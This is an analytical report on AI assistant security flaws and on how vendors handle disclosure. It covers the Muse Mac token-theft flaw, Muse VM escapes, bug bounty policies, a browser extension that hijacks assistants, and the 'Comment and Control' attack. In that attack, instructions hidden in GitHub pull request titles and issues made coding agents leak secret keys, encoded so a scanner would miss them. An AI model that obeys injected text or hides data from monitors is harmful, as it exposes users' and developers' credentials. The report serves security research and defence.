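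Meta executives told reporters that people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse therefore asks before taking sensitive actions but lets lower-risk ones proceed if the user has already authorised them. Yan's experiment modestly supports this design, because screening out routine requests spared people many prompts with little loss of protection. But participants still approved many requests they should have questioned, and Muse's users presumably will too.

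Muse's launch settings are a poor example of broad permissions from first use. The open-source agent OpenClaw is a better one, and public advisories document its defaults in detail. The problem with Muse is how much access one account accumulates after a user approves several requests. In *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, Columbus (2026) connected Muse to a Google spreadsheet, and it wrote a row of data there in nine seconds. He also found no console where an employer could see what employees had connected. Only the individual user can see the record of Muse's actions.

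### The Muse setting that any program could change

On 17 September, Meta released a version of its Mac app that could read local files, messages, notes and calendars if the user allowed it. The app kept running after the user closed its window. Four days later Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher who founded the non-profit Objective-See Foundation, said on X that he could turn the app into a backdoor.

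The flaw was in the dictation feature of Meta's Muse AI assistant. When a user clicked the microphone and spoke, the app sent the audio to one of Meta's servers, which transcribed it. Meta's developers had added a setting to change the server's address during testing, and they left it in the released version. Gil (2026), in *Meta Just Patched a Major Zero-Day Vulnerability in Its Muse AI Assistant*, explains that the setting was stored in the app's local preferences, where any other program running under the user's account could change it.

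In an attack, a malicious program would have replaced the address with that of the attacker's server. The next time the user dictated a request, the app would have sent the attacker the recording and an authentication token, a string of characters that Meta's servers use to verify that a request comes from the user's account. With the token, the attacker could have given Muse instructions and used the permissions the user had granted it.

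Wardle showed that a hijacked session could reach beyond the Mac. He used one to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and make it scan for nearby Bluetooth devices, Columbus reports. Tech Times UK's *'I'd Never Use Muse'* (2026) adds contacts, calendars and reminders to what he could reach. Muse would draft a text message but not send one silently, though it isn't clear whether Meta's approval rule or the iPhone's own restrictions prevented it. Wardle also told Ars Technica that he had written malicious files to the Mac's disk and taken pictures, often without any sign to the user.

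The setting's starting value was safe because it pointed to Meta, so this was not a weak default in the narrow sense of one that a different starting value would fix. The weakness was that the app let any program on the Mac change the address. That permission was a default in a broader sense, since it applied to everyone who installed the app and no user could switch it off. The developers also made a mistake by leaving a testing tool in the finished product, and Meta fixed the problem by removing the setting from the code.

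#### How much access an attacker already needed

David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, replied on X that this was "a local privilege escalation attack, not a remote exploit", meaning that the attacker must first get a program running on the victim's Mac under the victim's account. He therefore rated the practical risk as "quite low". *Muse Mac App Security Flaw Allows Hackers to Exploit the AI Agent* (Qureshi, 2026) reproduces his statement. Nobody disputes that the attack is local, and Wardle's own documentation describes it that way. The victim also had to use dictation after the attacker had changed the setting.

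Singleton's view of the risk also has some merit. If a Mac's owner has already let in a hostile program, one more weakness may seem to make little difference, because the program has other ways to attack. Mysk's *Silent Replacement of Trusted macOS App Executables* (2026) describes how a program without special privileges could replace the main file of any app downloaded from the web, so that the attacker's code ran when the user next opened the app. Apple judged that this needed no security fix.

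But getting a program onto a Mac is easier than the word "local" suggests. In a ClickFix attack, a web page shows a fake error or test with instructions to resolve it by pasting a command into the terminal. Wardle argued that a trick of this kind would have been enough. Arntz (2026), writing for the security company Malwarebytes in *Meta’s Muse AI assistant has a zero-day*, calls such initial access "far from impossible" and points to password-stealing software that already spreads among Mac users this way.

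Arntz's other argument, that Muse gathers many permissions in one place behind a login that is already open, seems more important. Ordinary malicious software has to search for passwords, documents and chats one at a time, and macOS asks the user before letting a new program use the camera or microphone. But the attacker needed no special macOS permissions, because Muse already had them. Stealing the token also gave access to accounts and devices that the malicious program could not have reached from the Mac alone. Meta described the attack accurately, but its estimate of the risk left out what the attacker stood to gain.

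Columbus points out that Muse's cloud protections did not fail in this case. They may not have helped much, though, because Meta's servers treat anyone with a valid token as the user, and permission prompts are of little use if the attacker can answer them.

#### Whether Meta had notice, and what it did

News outlets called the flaw a zero-day, meaning it became known before the vendor had a fix. Wardle published his warning, "Please don't install", along with working attack code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. It is unclear whether he had told Meta privately beforehand. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue*, wrote that the company "has been informed", but gave no date. Singleton thanked Wardle for "this report", which could refer to a private message or to the post on X. If Wardle found the flaw in the version released on 17 September,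 he could have given Meta at most four days' private notice.

Meta repaired the app within a day of Wardle's post. Singleton announced the new version shortly after midnight on 22 September, and Wardle confirmed that it worked. Microsoft took about eight months to repair the Copilot flaw that Varonis had reported privately. The two cases don't show which method of disclosure works better, because removing one setting is probably much less work than repairing a chain of three weaknesses. But they fit the finding by Arora and colleagues that vendors patch sooner once a flaw is public. Public disclosure also meant that, for some hours, anyone could download the attack code while every copy of the app was still vulnerable.

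Singleton told users about the flaw on X and wrote that Meta tries to be "extremely transparent" about Muse's security. He described the cause and the repair in more detail than most vendors do. But people who had installed the faulty version of the Mac app needed the update, and a post on X reaches only those who happen to see it. Press coverage was not always a reliable substitute. On 22 September, TechRadar reported that Meta had yet to issue a patch, several hours after Singleton had announced one.

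The number of people at risk is unknown. Columbus cites an estimate from the analytics company Sensor Tower that Muse was downloaded about 2.5 million times in its first 13 days, but that figure covers Muse as a whole. The Mac version was four days old, and only people who used dictation could have had a token stolen. No reports of real attacks have emerged.

### Muse flaws that came out through leaks

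On 25 September, The Information reported that an outside researcher had used Meta's bug bounty to report another Muse flaw from the same weeks, which could let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. Nobody had publicly disclosed the flaw before, according to Reuters' summary in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). Meta had initially rated it "SEV-2", its third-highest severity level, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026).

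Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning inside Muse, where it reaches far more users than a post on X would. But users can't learn from a general warning that an agent can be risky whether a particular flaw existed, who was exposed or for how long. Without The Information's story, users who saw the new warning could not have connected it with a flaw.

Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, drew on internal posts and an anonymous source at Meta to report that, in the weeks before the launch, engineers learned of several ways for a Muse agent to break out of its virtual machine. According to the source, at least one could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive internal databases at Meta. The matter reached Mark Zuckerberg, and teams worked nights and weekends from 27 August. Muse launched less than two weeks later, although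 Meta internally described the work as lasting "a handful of weeks and weekends".

The source called some of the protections "half-baked" and said that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. This is one person's account, and Koebler notes that a security rush before a big launch is not unusual. Meta told him it was proud of its work to make Muse safe. The company also offers up to $300,000 to anyone who reports a way out of the virtual machine, the largest reward listed in its bug bounty program.

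Several of these flaws were coding errors in Linux software that Meta had not written, but part of the remedy was to tighten defaults. The engineers reduced what the agents could access and limited the addresses that the machines running them could contact. Defaults matter even when the immediate cause is a bug, mainly because restrictions like these limit the damage from errors that nobody has found yet.

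Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* that in November the security company NebuSec described a chain of flaws that could let a single malicious web page expose a user's private chats with Muse. Singleton's defence in September, that the attacker must already be running a program on the victim's computer, does not apply to an attack that starts from a web page.

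### The cases compared

The table covers the six main cases. "Unknown" in the last column means no notice to users is publicly known, though a vendor may have sent one privately.

| Product | Nearest cause | What was exposed | Vendor's response | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat & Ask AI | Weak default, invisible to users | 300 million messages, over 25 million users | Fixed within hours | Unknown |
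| Moltbook | Weak default, invisible to users | 1.5 million account keys, 35,000 email addresses | Fixed within hours | Unknown |
| Bondu | Probably a coding error | Over 50,000 chats with children | Offline within minutes, fixed the next day | Message about security protocols |
| ChatGPT shared links | Unclear choice by the user | About 4,500 chats at first count, later nearly 100,000 | Option removed in about a day | Post on X |
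| Meta AI feed | Public audience for sharing, and users' error | No figure | Warning added | Warning before posting |
| Muse on the Mac | Misplaced trust in local programs, and a leftover testing tool | No figure | Fixed within a day | Post on X |

The vendors acted much faster than in the Copilot case, but the famous cases may not be typical. Most had simple causes, and a company can close a database or remove a tick box in an afternoon. In several, a journalist had already published the story or was about to.

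Exposure figures count what an outsider could have read, and nobody knows how much anyone did read. They can also make a case look larger than it was. Moltbook's 1.5 million keys belonged to agents, and Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind those agents, an average of nearly 90 each.

### Why the cases give no rate

These products are not a random sample. Thacker looked at Bondu because a neighbour had ordered its toys and asked him about them. Wardle specialises in Macs, and Muse was the most talked-about new Mac app of the month. Journalists noticed the Discover feed because it was public. People examine an assistant from Meta within days, but they might never notice a little-known one with worse settings.

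Harry's work comes closest to a survey. He scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the Firebase weakness in 103 of them. This result covers only the apps he chose and one kind of database error, so it doesn't show that half of all AI apps expose their users' chats.

The cases also do not show whether AI products are less secure than other products. Open databases were common long before chatbots, and the mistakes at Codeway and Moltbook had nothing to do with language models. An AI product's database may hold more sensitive data, since people tell an assistant things they would not put in a shopping app.

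Flaws that vendors fixed quietly are missing too. Two of the Muse problems are public only because someone at Meta talked or a reporter obtained documents, and a company with fewer reporters watching it could have had the same problems without outsiders knowing. Estimating how common weak defaults are would require running the same checks on a random sample of AI products.

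## What vendors' written policies accept and exclude

A researcher who finds a weak default in an AI assistant usually looks first for the vendor's vulnerability disclosure policy. Many AI vendors have none, and most of the others do not mention AI in theirs.

### Which vendors have a policy

The broadest evidence comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study that looked for the policies of 264 AI vendors. The researchers took the vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market-research company, in nine categories ranging from generative AI apps to data-science platforms. They excluded companies that only put someone else's chatbot on their website. They searched bug bounty platforms, web search engines, the vendors' own sites and security.txt files, where websites list their security contacts.

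One study found that 40% of the vendors it examined ran a bug bounty, 16% had a policy but paid nothing, and 8% gave only a contact address. The other 36% had no public channel for reports. Only 8% of companies that build their own language models lacked a channel, compared with 68% of data-science platforms.

Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues divided what these vendors wrote about AI into 422 passages and labelled each by topic. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One author labelled the rest.

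Vendors that mentioned AI also made more promises to researchers. Two thirds of them offered a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others, and they were twice as likely to commit to a response time. This is probably because they have experienced security teams, which write longer policies on every subject. Only about half of each group had any rules about publication.

### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

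Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 vendors into three profiles, with subtypes.

| Profile | Vendors | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive (46) | 9 | Invited AI reports and explained which ones count |
| | 29 | Added AI products or flaws to their existing lists, with little explanation |
| | 8 | Kept AI issues out of the main programme but offered another, unpaid channel |
| Silent (115) | 66 | Published a policy that did not mention AI |
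| | 49 | Did the same, but on a platform whose report form has AI categories |
| Restrictive (103) | 96 | Had no channel for any report |
| | 7 | Explicitly refused AI reports |

The nine vendors that invited AI reports include Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. The "proactive" category also includes some fairly reluctant companies, such as OpenAI, which was among the eight with a separate, unpaid channel for reports.

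The label "restrictive" is misleading too, because nearly all the vendors in that group had published no way to contact them. Vendors whose policies don't mention AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has such a policy but has patched a flaw that let attackers run code through a prompt injection. The counts also don't quite add up, since the proactive vendors and the seven that refused AI reports total 53, but only 48 vendors supposedly mentioned AI.

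Most of the AI rules are recent. The travel site Tripadvisor wrote the earliest in December 2018, to exclude its AI product. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in 2025 by August. Piao and colleagues also report that Asana, which makes project-management software, accepted prompt injection in 2020. That date is doubtful because the term "prompt injection" only came into use in 2022.

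### Which flaws vendors accept

In the policies that discuss AI, Piao and colleagues counted 140 mentions of specific kinds of flaw and recorded whether the vendor accepted or excluded each one. The table shows the kinds most relevant here, with percentages calculated from their counts.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
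| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Piao and colleagues give both 17% and 14% for hallucination, and both 45% and 42% for harmful output. Their counts support 14% and 45%. The 17% may come from dividing the one acceptance by the six exclusions instead of by all seven mentions.

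These are percentages of a small number of mentions. Only 14 policies mentioned prompt injection, so the 71% does not mean that most AI vendors accept it.

Vendors were more likely to accept a flaw when they described it by its effect on security, such as access to another customer's data (29 of 32 mentions, or 91%), than when they described it by technique, such as prompt injection or data poisoning (40 of 58, or 69%). Jailbreaks account for much of the gap, and without them the share for techniques rises to 79%. Vendors nearly always accept model extraction, which is also a technique, presumably because they are the victims. Google explained that its models contain sensitive intellectual property.

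The same flaw can often be described by its technique or by its effect. Varonis reported a prompt injection attack on Copilot that Microsoft's advisory called "information disclosure". Researchers may therefore improve their chances of having a report accepted by first stating what an attacker could obtain and then explaining the technique.

Piao and colleagues linked 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these entries, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on the press, which probably exaggerates the mismatch, because reporters are more likely to cover misinformation than a quietly repaired leak.

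### The reasons vendors give for exclusions

When explaining their exclusions, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five cited poor reproducibility, four cited low risk, and two said there was no direct fix.

**No demonstrable impact.** Asana excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact". This is the most defensible reason for exclusion, because it separates people who jailbreak their own chat from a stranger who hijacks someone else's. Researchers can usually demonstrate impact safely by using one of their own accounts to attack another. The standard works badly when harm occurs without an attacker. If an agent deletes its user's files by mistake, a reviewer looking for a security breach may find none.

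**Expected behaviour.** The travel company Skyscanner described some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". That is a fair answer to a report of an odd chatbot reply, but a weak general rule, because the vendor decides what behaviour is expected. The CVE Program's rules on insecure defaults refer instead to what users would expect from the documentation. By that standard, a vendor would have to show that it had told users about the behaviour, even if its engineers had intended it.

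Meta excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Language models choose their words partly at random, so an injected instruction may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and reviewers need a threshold for how often it must work. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched on 25 March, requires a prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026).

But attackers can try more than once. Suppose an injected email hijacks an agent one time in five, and an attacker sends the same person ten of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A low success rate makes a report harder to check, but OpenAI's threshold would exclude this attack even though it would eventually work on most targets.

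OpenAI argued that model-security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". It had taken a similar position when it opened its first bounty, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023). Google wrote that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Both companies are right about the models themselves, but vendors can limit the damage, and a good bug report shows where a limit is missing.

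The companies also pay for some flaws they can't fully fix. In a private programme, OpenAI (2026) offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its safeguards on dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a system meant to block information about weapons of mass destruction.

In its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google wrote that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features" to explain why these problems need their own programme. It wrote that such features often shouldn't be disabled but do need protection against misuse at scale, and it accepted reports about them. The remark is easy to misread as a refusal, and Piao and colleagues, who took their title from it, cite it as an example of the reasoning behind exclusions.

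GitHub wrote that it would "accept the low risk as a security/usability trade-off". Vendors choose many defaults this way, but users bear most of the loss, and outsiders can't check the decision without seeing the vendor's estimate of the risk.

### What the main programmes accept and pay in late 2026

Several large vendors have rewritten their rules since Piao and colleagues stopped collecting data. Google opened a separate AI programme in October 2025. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* and Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* list its categories and rewards. OpenAI followed with its Safety Bug Bounty, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top payment. Anthropic last revised its policy in May 2026. The current form of Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers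 the consumer versions of Copilot, dates from October 2026.

| Programme | Accepted for assistants and agents | Proof required | Highest listed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Injected text that hijacks a user's agent or leaks their data; other harmful actions by agents | Injection works at least half the time; other harm is plausible and material | $7,500 |
| Google, AI | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, or extract sensitive data | For changes to an account, a clear security impact | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
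| Microsoft, Copilot | Flaws of at least moderate severity on the web, in Edge and Windows, on phones, and in WhatsApp and Telegram | Works on the latest version; a prompt injection must affect someone besides the attacker | $30,000 |
| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Working demonstration | No maximum in the policy |

All four companies treat jailbreaks differently from attacks on other people. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude jailbreaks from these programmes, although Anthropic gives an email address for reporting them. Microsoft excludes any prompt injection that harms only the person who typed it, and Google applied the same reasoning to jailbreaks in the policy that Piao and colleagues read.

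Anthropic's policy covers flaws in the company's code and excludes "issues related to model content and responses", but it doesn't mention prompt injection. If a web page tricks Claude into sending out a user's file, a researcher could argue that the missing safeguard is a flaw in the code, while a reviewer could argue that the model gave a bad response.

How OpenAI classifies a flaw affects how much it pays for the report. In November 2026 it raised the rewards in its older Security Bug Bounty. Critical flaws in products such as ChatGPT now earn up to $30,000, and exceptional ones up to $100,000 before bonuses, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. An ordinary coding error that exposed a user's mail could fall under that programme, but a prompt injection that exposed the same mail belongs under the safety programme, where the announced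 maximum was $7,500. OpenAI's staff can move reports between the two programmes, which may reduce the difference.

Google has dealt with this problem more directly. It admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" and put one panel in charge of all the rewards. SecurityWeek reports that the panel will pay the highest amount available under either the security or the abuse rules, so choosing the wrong label doesn't reduce a researcher's reward.

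The maximum payments are a poor guide to what most finders receive. Quinn reported in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that the first two safety rewards averaged $500. Payments in the security programme had averaged about $591 over the previous three months, when its maximum was $100,000. The averages may have risen since, because OpenAI more than quadrupled the midpoints of its payment ranges for medium, high and critical flaws.

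#### The rising demand for proof

Microsoft pays ten times as much for a complete report as for an incomplete one. For a critical information-disclosure flaw in Copilot, it pays $12,000 for a complete report and $1,200 for an incomplete one. OpenAI multiplies its payment for a high-quality report, and it values a reliable demonstration because engineers can use it to isolate the bug. To earn the top payment under OpenAI's safety programme, a report must also suggest clear remedies.

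Vendors restrict which reports they accept partly because they receive AI-written reports of flaws that do not exist. Google suspended its open-source software bounty in autumn 2026 because of such reports but kept its other programmes open, according to *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026). Anthropic may close unproven reports from scanners or AI without further investigation. These rules save reviewers time, but they also discourage ordinary users, who may notice an assistant doing something alarming without being able to build a working attack to prove it.

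Anthropic treats anything in beta or "research preview" as less important for the first month after release, while OpenAI plans short campaigns that pay extra to people who test newly launched features. OpenAI's approach seems better for users, since outsiders have had little time to examine a new feature, and the flaw in Muse's Mac app came to light within four days of the app's release.

### How the policies treat weak defaults

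Vendors' existing policies easily cover defaults that let strangers read private data. The exposure of Codeway's open database would count as unauthorized data access, which no vendor in the study excluded. Defaults that give an agent too much freedom are harder to report, because the vendor can say the agent did what its settings allowed.

In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, a developer can turn on a mode that accepts edits automatically. The tool can then change every file in its working folder, and other software may run those files. Under Anthropic's policy, the person who turned the mode on is responsible for this. That is reasonable for someone who understands the consequences, but permission to edit files does not sound like permission to run programs. The mode is at least off by default, and the same argument would be much weaker for a setting that users had never chosen.

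Microsoft's exclusions are more open to interpretation. Its consumer Copilot programme typically pays nothing for flaws "based on user configuration or action", such as those that depend on unlikely user actions. The same applies to whole categories of flaw for which Microsoft is investigating broad fixes. Prompt injection could easily be one of these categories, although the programme does not name it. Anthropic similarly warns that it is working on a general fix for attacks that bypass Claude Code's permission prompt, and expects to close many reports of them as duplicates.

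Some vendors pay little or nothing for reports of flaws that they address by changing the documentation. Anthropic may pay $100 for such a report, and Microsoft excluded these flaws from a bounty event for the workplace version of Copilot in February and March 2026. Clear documentation also helps a vendor refuse a CVE, which is a public record of a flaw. A company could therefore avoid both a full payment and a public record by leaving a risky setting on and describing it better.

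OpenAI's safety programme has perhaps the most promising clause for reporting weak defaults. The company will consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Changing a default is such a step. But OpenAI decides case by case, so a researcher can't know in advance whether a report will qualify.

### When researchers may publish

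OpenAI (2025) asks finders in its *CVE assignment policy* to keep the details of a flaw private while it works on a fix. Once it has a fix or an adequate workaround, it agrees on a publication date with them. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have written confirmation from the company. Microsoft requires participants to follow coordinated disclosure.

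Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets a deadline in these documents after which the finder may publish anyway. CERT/CC's 45-day and Project Zero's 90-day deadlines exist to prevent such open-ended waits. Project Zero's practice of naming the affected product within about a week would break Anthropic's rule.

Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the policy. A researcher who breaks the policy by publishing after 90 days without confirmation might lose that protection. Anthropic might well choose not to sue, but an independent researcher would have to risk a lawsuit.

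OpenAI's policy also affects what the public learns after a repair. The company generally assigns CVEs to flaws in software it distributes, such as an app on the user's computer, but not to flaws on its servers. Microsoft, by contrast, promises to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws. If ChatGPT had a flaw like the one in Copilot, OpenAI could repair it without creating a CVE record.

OpenAI also does not assign CVEs for "misconfigurations". If it counts insecure defaults as misconfigurations, its policy conflicts with the CVE Program's rule that they should be considered vulnerabilities.

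### Whether AI flaws need their own rules

Vendors that add an AI product to an existing list of covered products assume that their ordinary rules are adequate for it. There is a good case for this, since a leaked mailbox does the same harm whether the attacker used a database error or a prompt injection, and the vendor has the same reason to pay for the report. Of the 33 bounty programs with public prices for AI flaws, 20 used the same price list for AI and ordinary flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

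General rules can also cover flaws that nobody thought to list. Microsoft's "In Scope By Default" policy now accepts some valuable research outside the company's named programmes. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* cites this policy as part of the reason the company paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers in a year. Specific rules often exclude flaws. About a third of the 140 mentions that Piao and colleagues counted were of things researchers should not report.

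The first argument for separate rules is that reports of AI flaws need different evidence. An ordinary bug usually behaves the same way every time, so reviewers have not needed a minimum success rate. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about disclosure policy, points out that to reproduce a flaw in an agent, reviewers may also need to know which accounts the user had connected and what the agent had stored in memory, details that ordinary report forms rarely have fields for.

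Many assistants run on another company's model, so a researcher may not know which company can fix a flaw. Microsoft tells researchers who study Copilot to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. The distinction makes sense in theory, but someone who sees Copilot follow instructions in a malicious email cannot easily tell whether the fault is in the model or in Microsoft's software.

The two positions are compatible if vendors keep the ordinary test for what counts as a flaw and add rules about how to prove it. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, the rules of a bounty for generative AI, comes close to this. For AI apps and agents, the test is whether an attacker can make the software read, write or execute something without permission. If the attack changes only the model's output, the report goes to a separate category for jailbreaks. Researchers can apply that test without deciding whether prompt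 injection is a new kind of vulnerability.

Ordinary security-reporting rules still do not adequately cover harm that occurs without an attacker. OpenAI now accepts some reports of such harm under its safety programme, which is the best evidence that at least one large vendor found its older rules too narrow. Google and Microsoft, which handle very large numbers of reports, have also written special rules for AI. Their experience is some evidence that such rules are useful, although they can afford more specialised staff than a small company can.

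### Limits of the policy study

Piao and colleagues studied vendors' written policies, but vendors may act differently, as Cursor did. Their study also leaves out vendors' internal testing, and ten of the bounty programs were private, so the researchers could not see their scope. Even an accepted report may not lead to a public warning. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes flaws in coding tools for which all three companies paid bounties but published no advisories.

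Gartner's lists favour established products. The sample includes the makers of the best-known assistants, but probably not small toy companies such as Bondu. Piao and colleagues' preliminary checks suggest that smaller vendors have not yet written rules for AI flaws, so the 18% figure may be too high for the whole market.

The data end in August 2025, before Google opened its AI programme and OpenAI began to pay for reports of prompt injections against its agents. OpenAI would probably no longer be grouped with the vendors that offered only a separate, unpaid reporting channel. Nobody has repeated the count for the other 263 vendors.

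## How different vendors handled the same flaw

Vendors don't always act as their policies suggest. Their conduct is hard to compare across separate cases because flaws such as those in Copilot and Muse had little in common. But researchers sometimes try one attack on several products and report it to every vendor. The flaw is then roughly the same, so differences in payment, fixes and public notice are more likely to come from the vendors themselves.

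### One browser extension, five assistants

In September 2026 Gal Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, showed that a single browser extension could take over the AI assistants in Chrome, Microsoft Edge, Perplexity's Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome add-on. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains the method.

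Each of these assistants has two parts. One runs on the vendor's servers and decides what to do. The other runs inside the browser, where it can read the screen and take actions. It accepts commands from only one trusted website, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome. An extension is allowed to change web pages but should not be able to control the browser. Weizman's extension inserted code into the trusted website and sent commands from there, which the part inside the browser accepted as the vendor's. The extension needed two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use.

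The victim must already have installed the malicious extension, just as the attack on Muse's Mac app needed a hostile program on the computer. These were demonstrations, and Weizman reported no real attacks.

| Product | What the extension could do | Bounty | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Read local files, use the camera and microphone, take screenshots, leak the browser profile | $7,000 | CVE-2026-0628 (CVSS 8.8) |
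| Perplexity Comet | Control the agent, read local files, take screenshots, leak the browser profile and browsing history | $7,000 | None |
| Microsoft Edge | Control the agent | $5,000 | CVE-2026-55945 (CVSS 4.2) |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | $900 | None |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | $600 | None |

Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome are the closest comparison because the listed effect, "control the agent", was the same in all three. Microsoft paid more than eight times as much as Anthropic, and only Microsoft's flaw received a CVE. But that description is broad, and an agent that can do more is more useful to an attacker. Edge also has far more users than Opera Neon, which may justify a larger reward.

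The lack of a CVE for Comet's flaw is harder to explain. Forever Security considered Comet the worst of the five because a hijacked agent could read any file on the computer. Perplexity evidently took the report seriously, since it paid as much as Google did. Comet is also prominent enough to come preloaded on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones, according to the newsletter article *open sesame*.

Google fixed the flaw in Chrome in early January 2026, and Weizman published that part of the work in March. Microsoft fixed it in Edge on 2 July. From March on, any company with a similar product could have read about the method and tried it on its own software, but it is unclear whether any did.

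Google and Microsoft issued patches, while the other vendors paid bounties, according to Trent's *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (2026). A bounty shows that the vendor accepted the report, but not that it repaired the product. Bounties also give users no version number to check. Chrome and Edge users can look up the CVE and compare versions, but users of the other three products have no such record and depend on Forever Security's account.

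### Instructions hidden in GitHub comments

An earlier comparison, published on 15 April 2026, covers tools for software developers. It is also relevant to consumers, because the vendors also make Gemini, Claude and Microsoft Copilot, and an attacker who steals a developer's keys may be able to tamper with software that consumers later install.

Developers on GitHub keep a project's code in a repository. Outsiders can often propose a change to the code (a pull request) or report a problem (an issue). GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs automatically, can start an AI agent that reviews the change or answers the report. The agent reads text written by a stranger while it has access to the project's secret keys.

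Aonan Guan, a security engineer, found that he could use that text to make the agents reveal the keys, and named the attack "Comment and Control". Johns Hopkins University researchers Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong helped him test it on more agents. His account, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), describes three versions of the attack.

Guan put commands in the title of a pull request. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which looks for vulnerabilities, ran them and posted the keys in its review as a "security finding". Google's Gemini CLI Action published its own key in a public comment. GitHub's Copilot Agent had three extra protections, including a scanner that looks for keys before the agent publishes anything. To get past them, Guan hid his instructions in a part of a GitHub issue that people reading the page couldn't see,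 and had the agent encode the keys so the scanner did not recognise them. The attack on Copilot also needed a developer to assign the issue to it.

| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub (owned by Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial response | Asked whether the attack could steal more sensitive data | Accepted the report | Closed it as a known issue |
| Payment | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Vendor's assessment | Critical, CVSS 9.4 | No public score | "Architectural limitation" |
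| Change | Blocked one command, updated the documentation | Added warnings to the model's instructions | Said it was exploring further restrictions |
| CVE or advisory | None | None | None |

Anthropic received the report in October 2025, then paid for it and raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 in November, according to The Next Web. The $100 payment looks very small for a critical flaw. It matches what Anthropic's current policy may pay for a report the company resolves by changing documentation, but Anthropic revised that policy in May 2026, six months after paying Guan, so the match may be a coincidence.

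Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That may be accurate, but it is an odd limitation for a security tool that reads strangers' contributions. And if Anthropic had to update its documentation to make the risk clear, earlier users had some reason to expect better protection.

Anthropic's repair was also narrow. It blocked "ps", a command that lists running programs and can reveal their keys, but Guan pointed out that another command can obtain the same information. He told SecurityWeek, in *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, that he had not attempted a full bypass of the repaired tool. He also said that Google had left the agent's tools unchanged and only strengthened the wording of its instructions.

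GitHub closed the report, saying that the problem was already known and that it could not reproduce it, two reasons that are hard to reconcile. Guan replied with parts of Copilot's program showing that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid him in March 2026, but presented the money as thanks for a thoughtful submission. A less skilled or less stubborn researcher would probably have given up after GitHub's first reply.

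One argument for the vendors' silence is that the pull-request attack mainly threatened projects that had changed a GitHub default. Guan acknowledged that GitHub by default withholds a project's secrets from pull requests that come from outside copies of the repository, so the 9.4 score may overstate how many people were in danger. But the projects that had changed the setting most needed a warning, and without a CVE, as The Next Web points out, their security software would not flag an old version of the tool.

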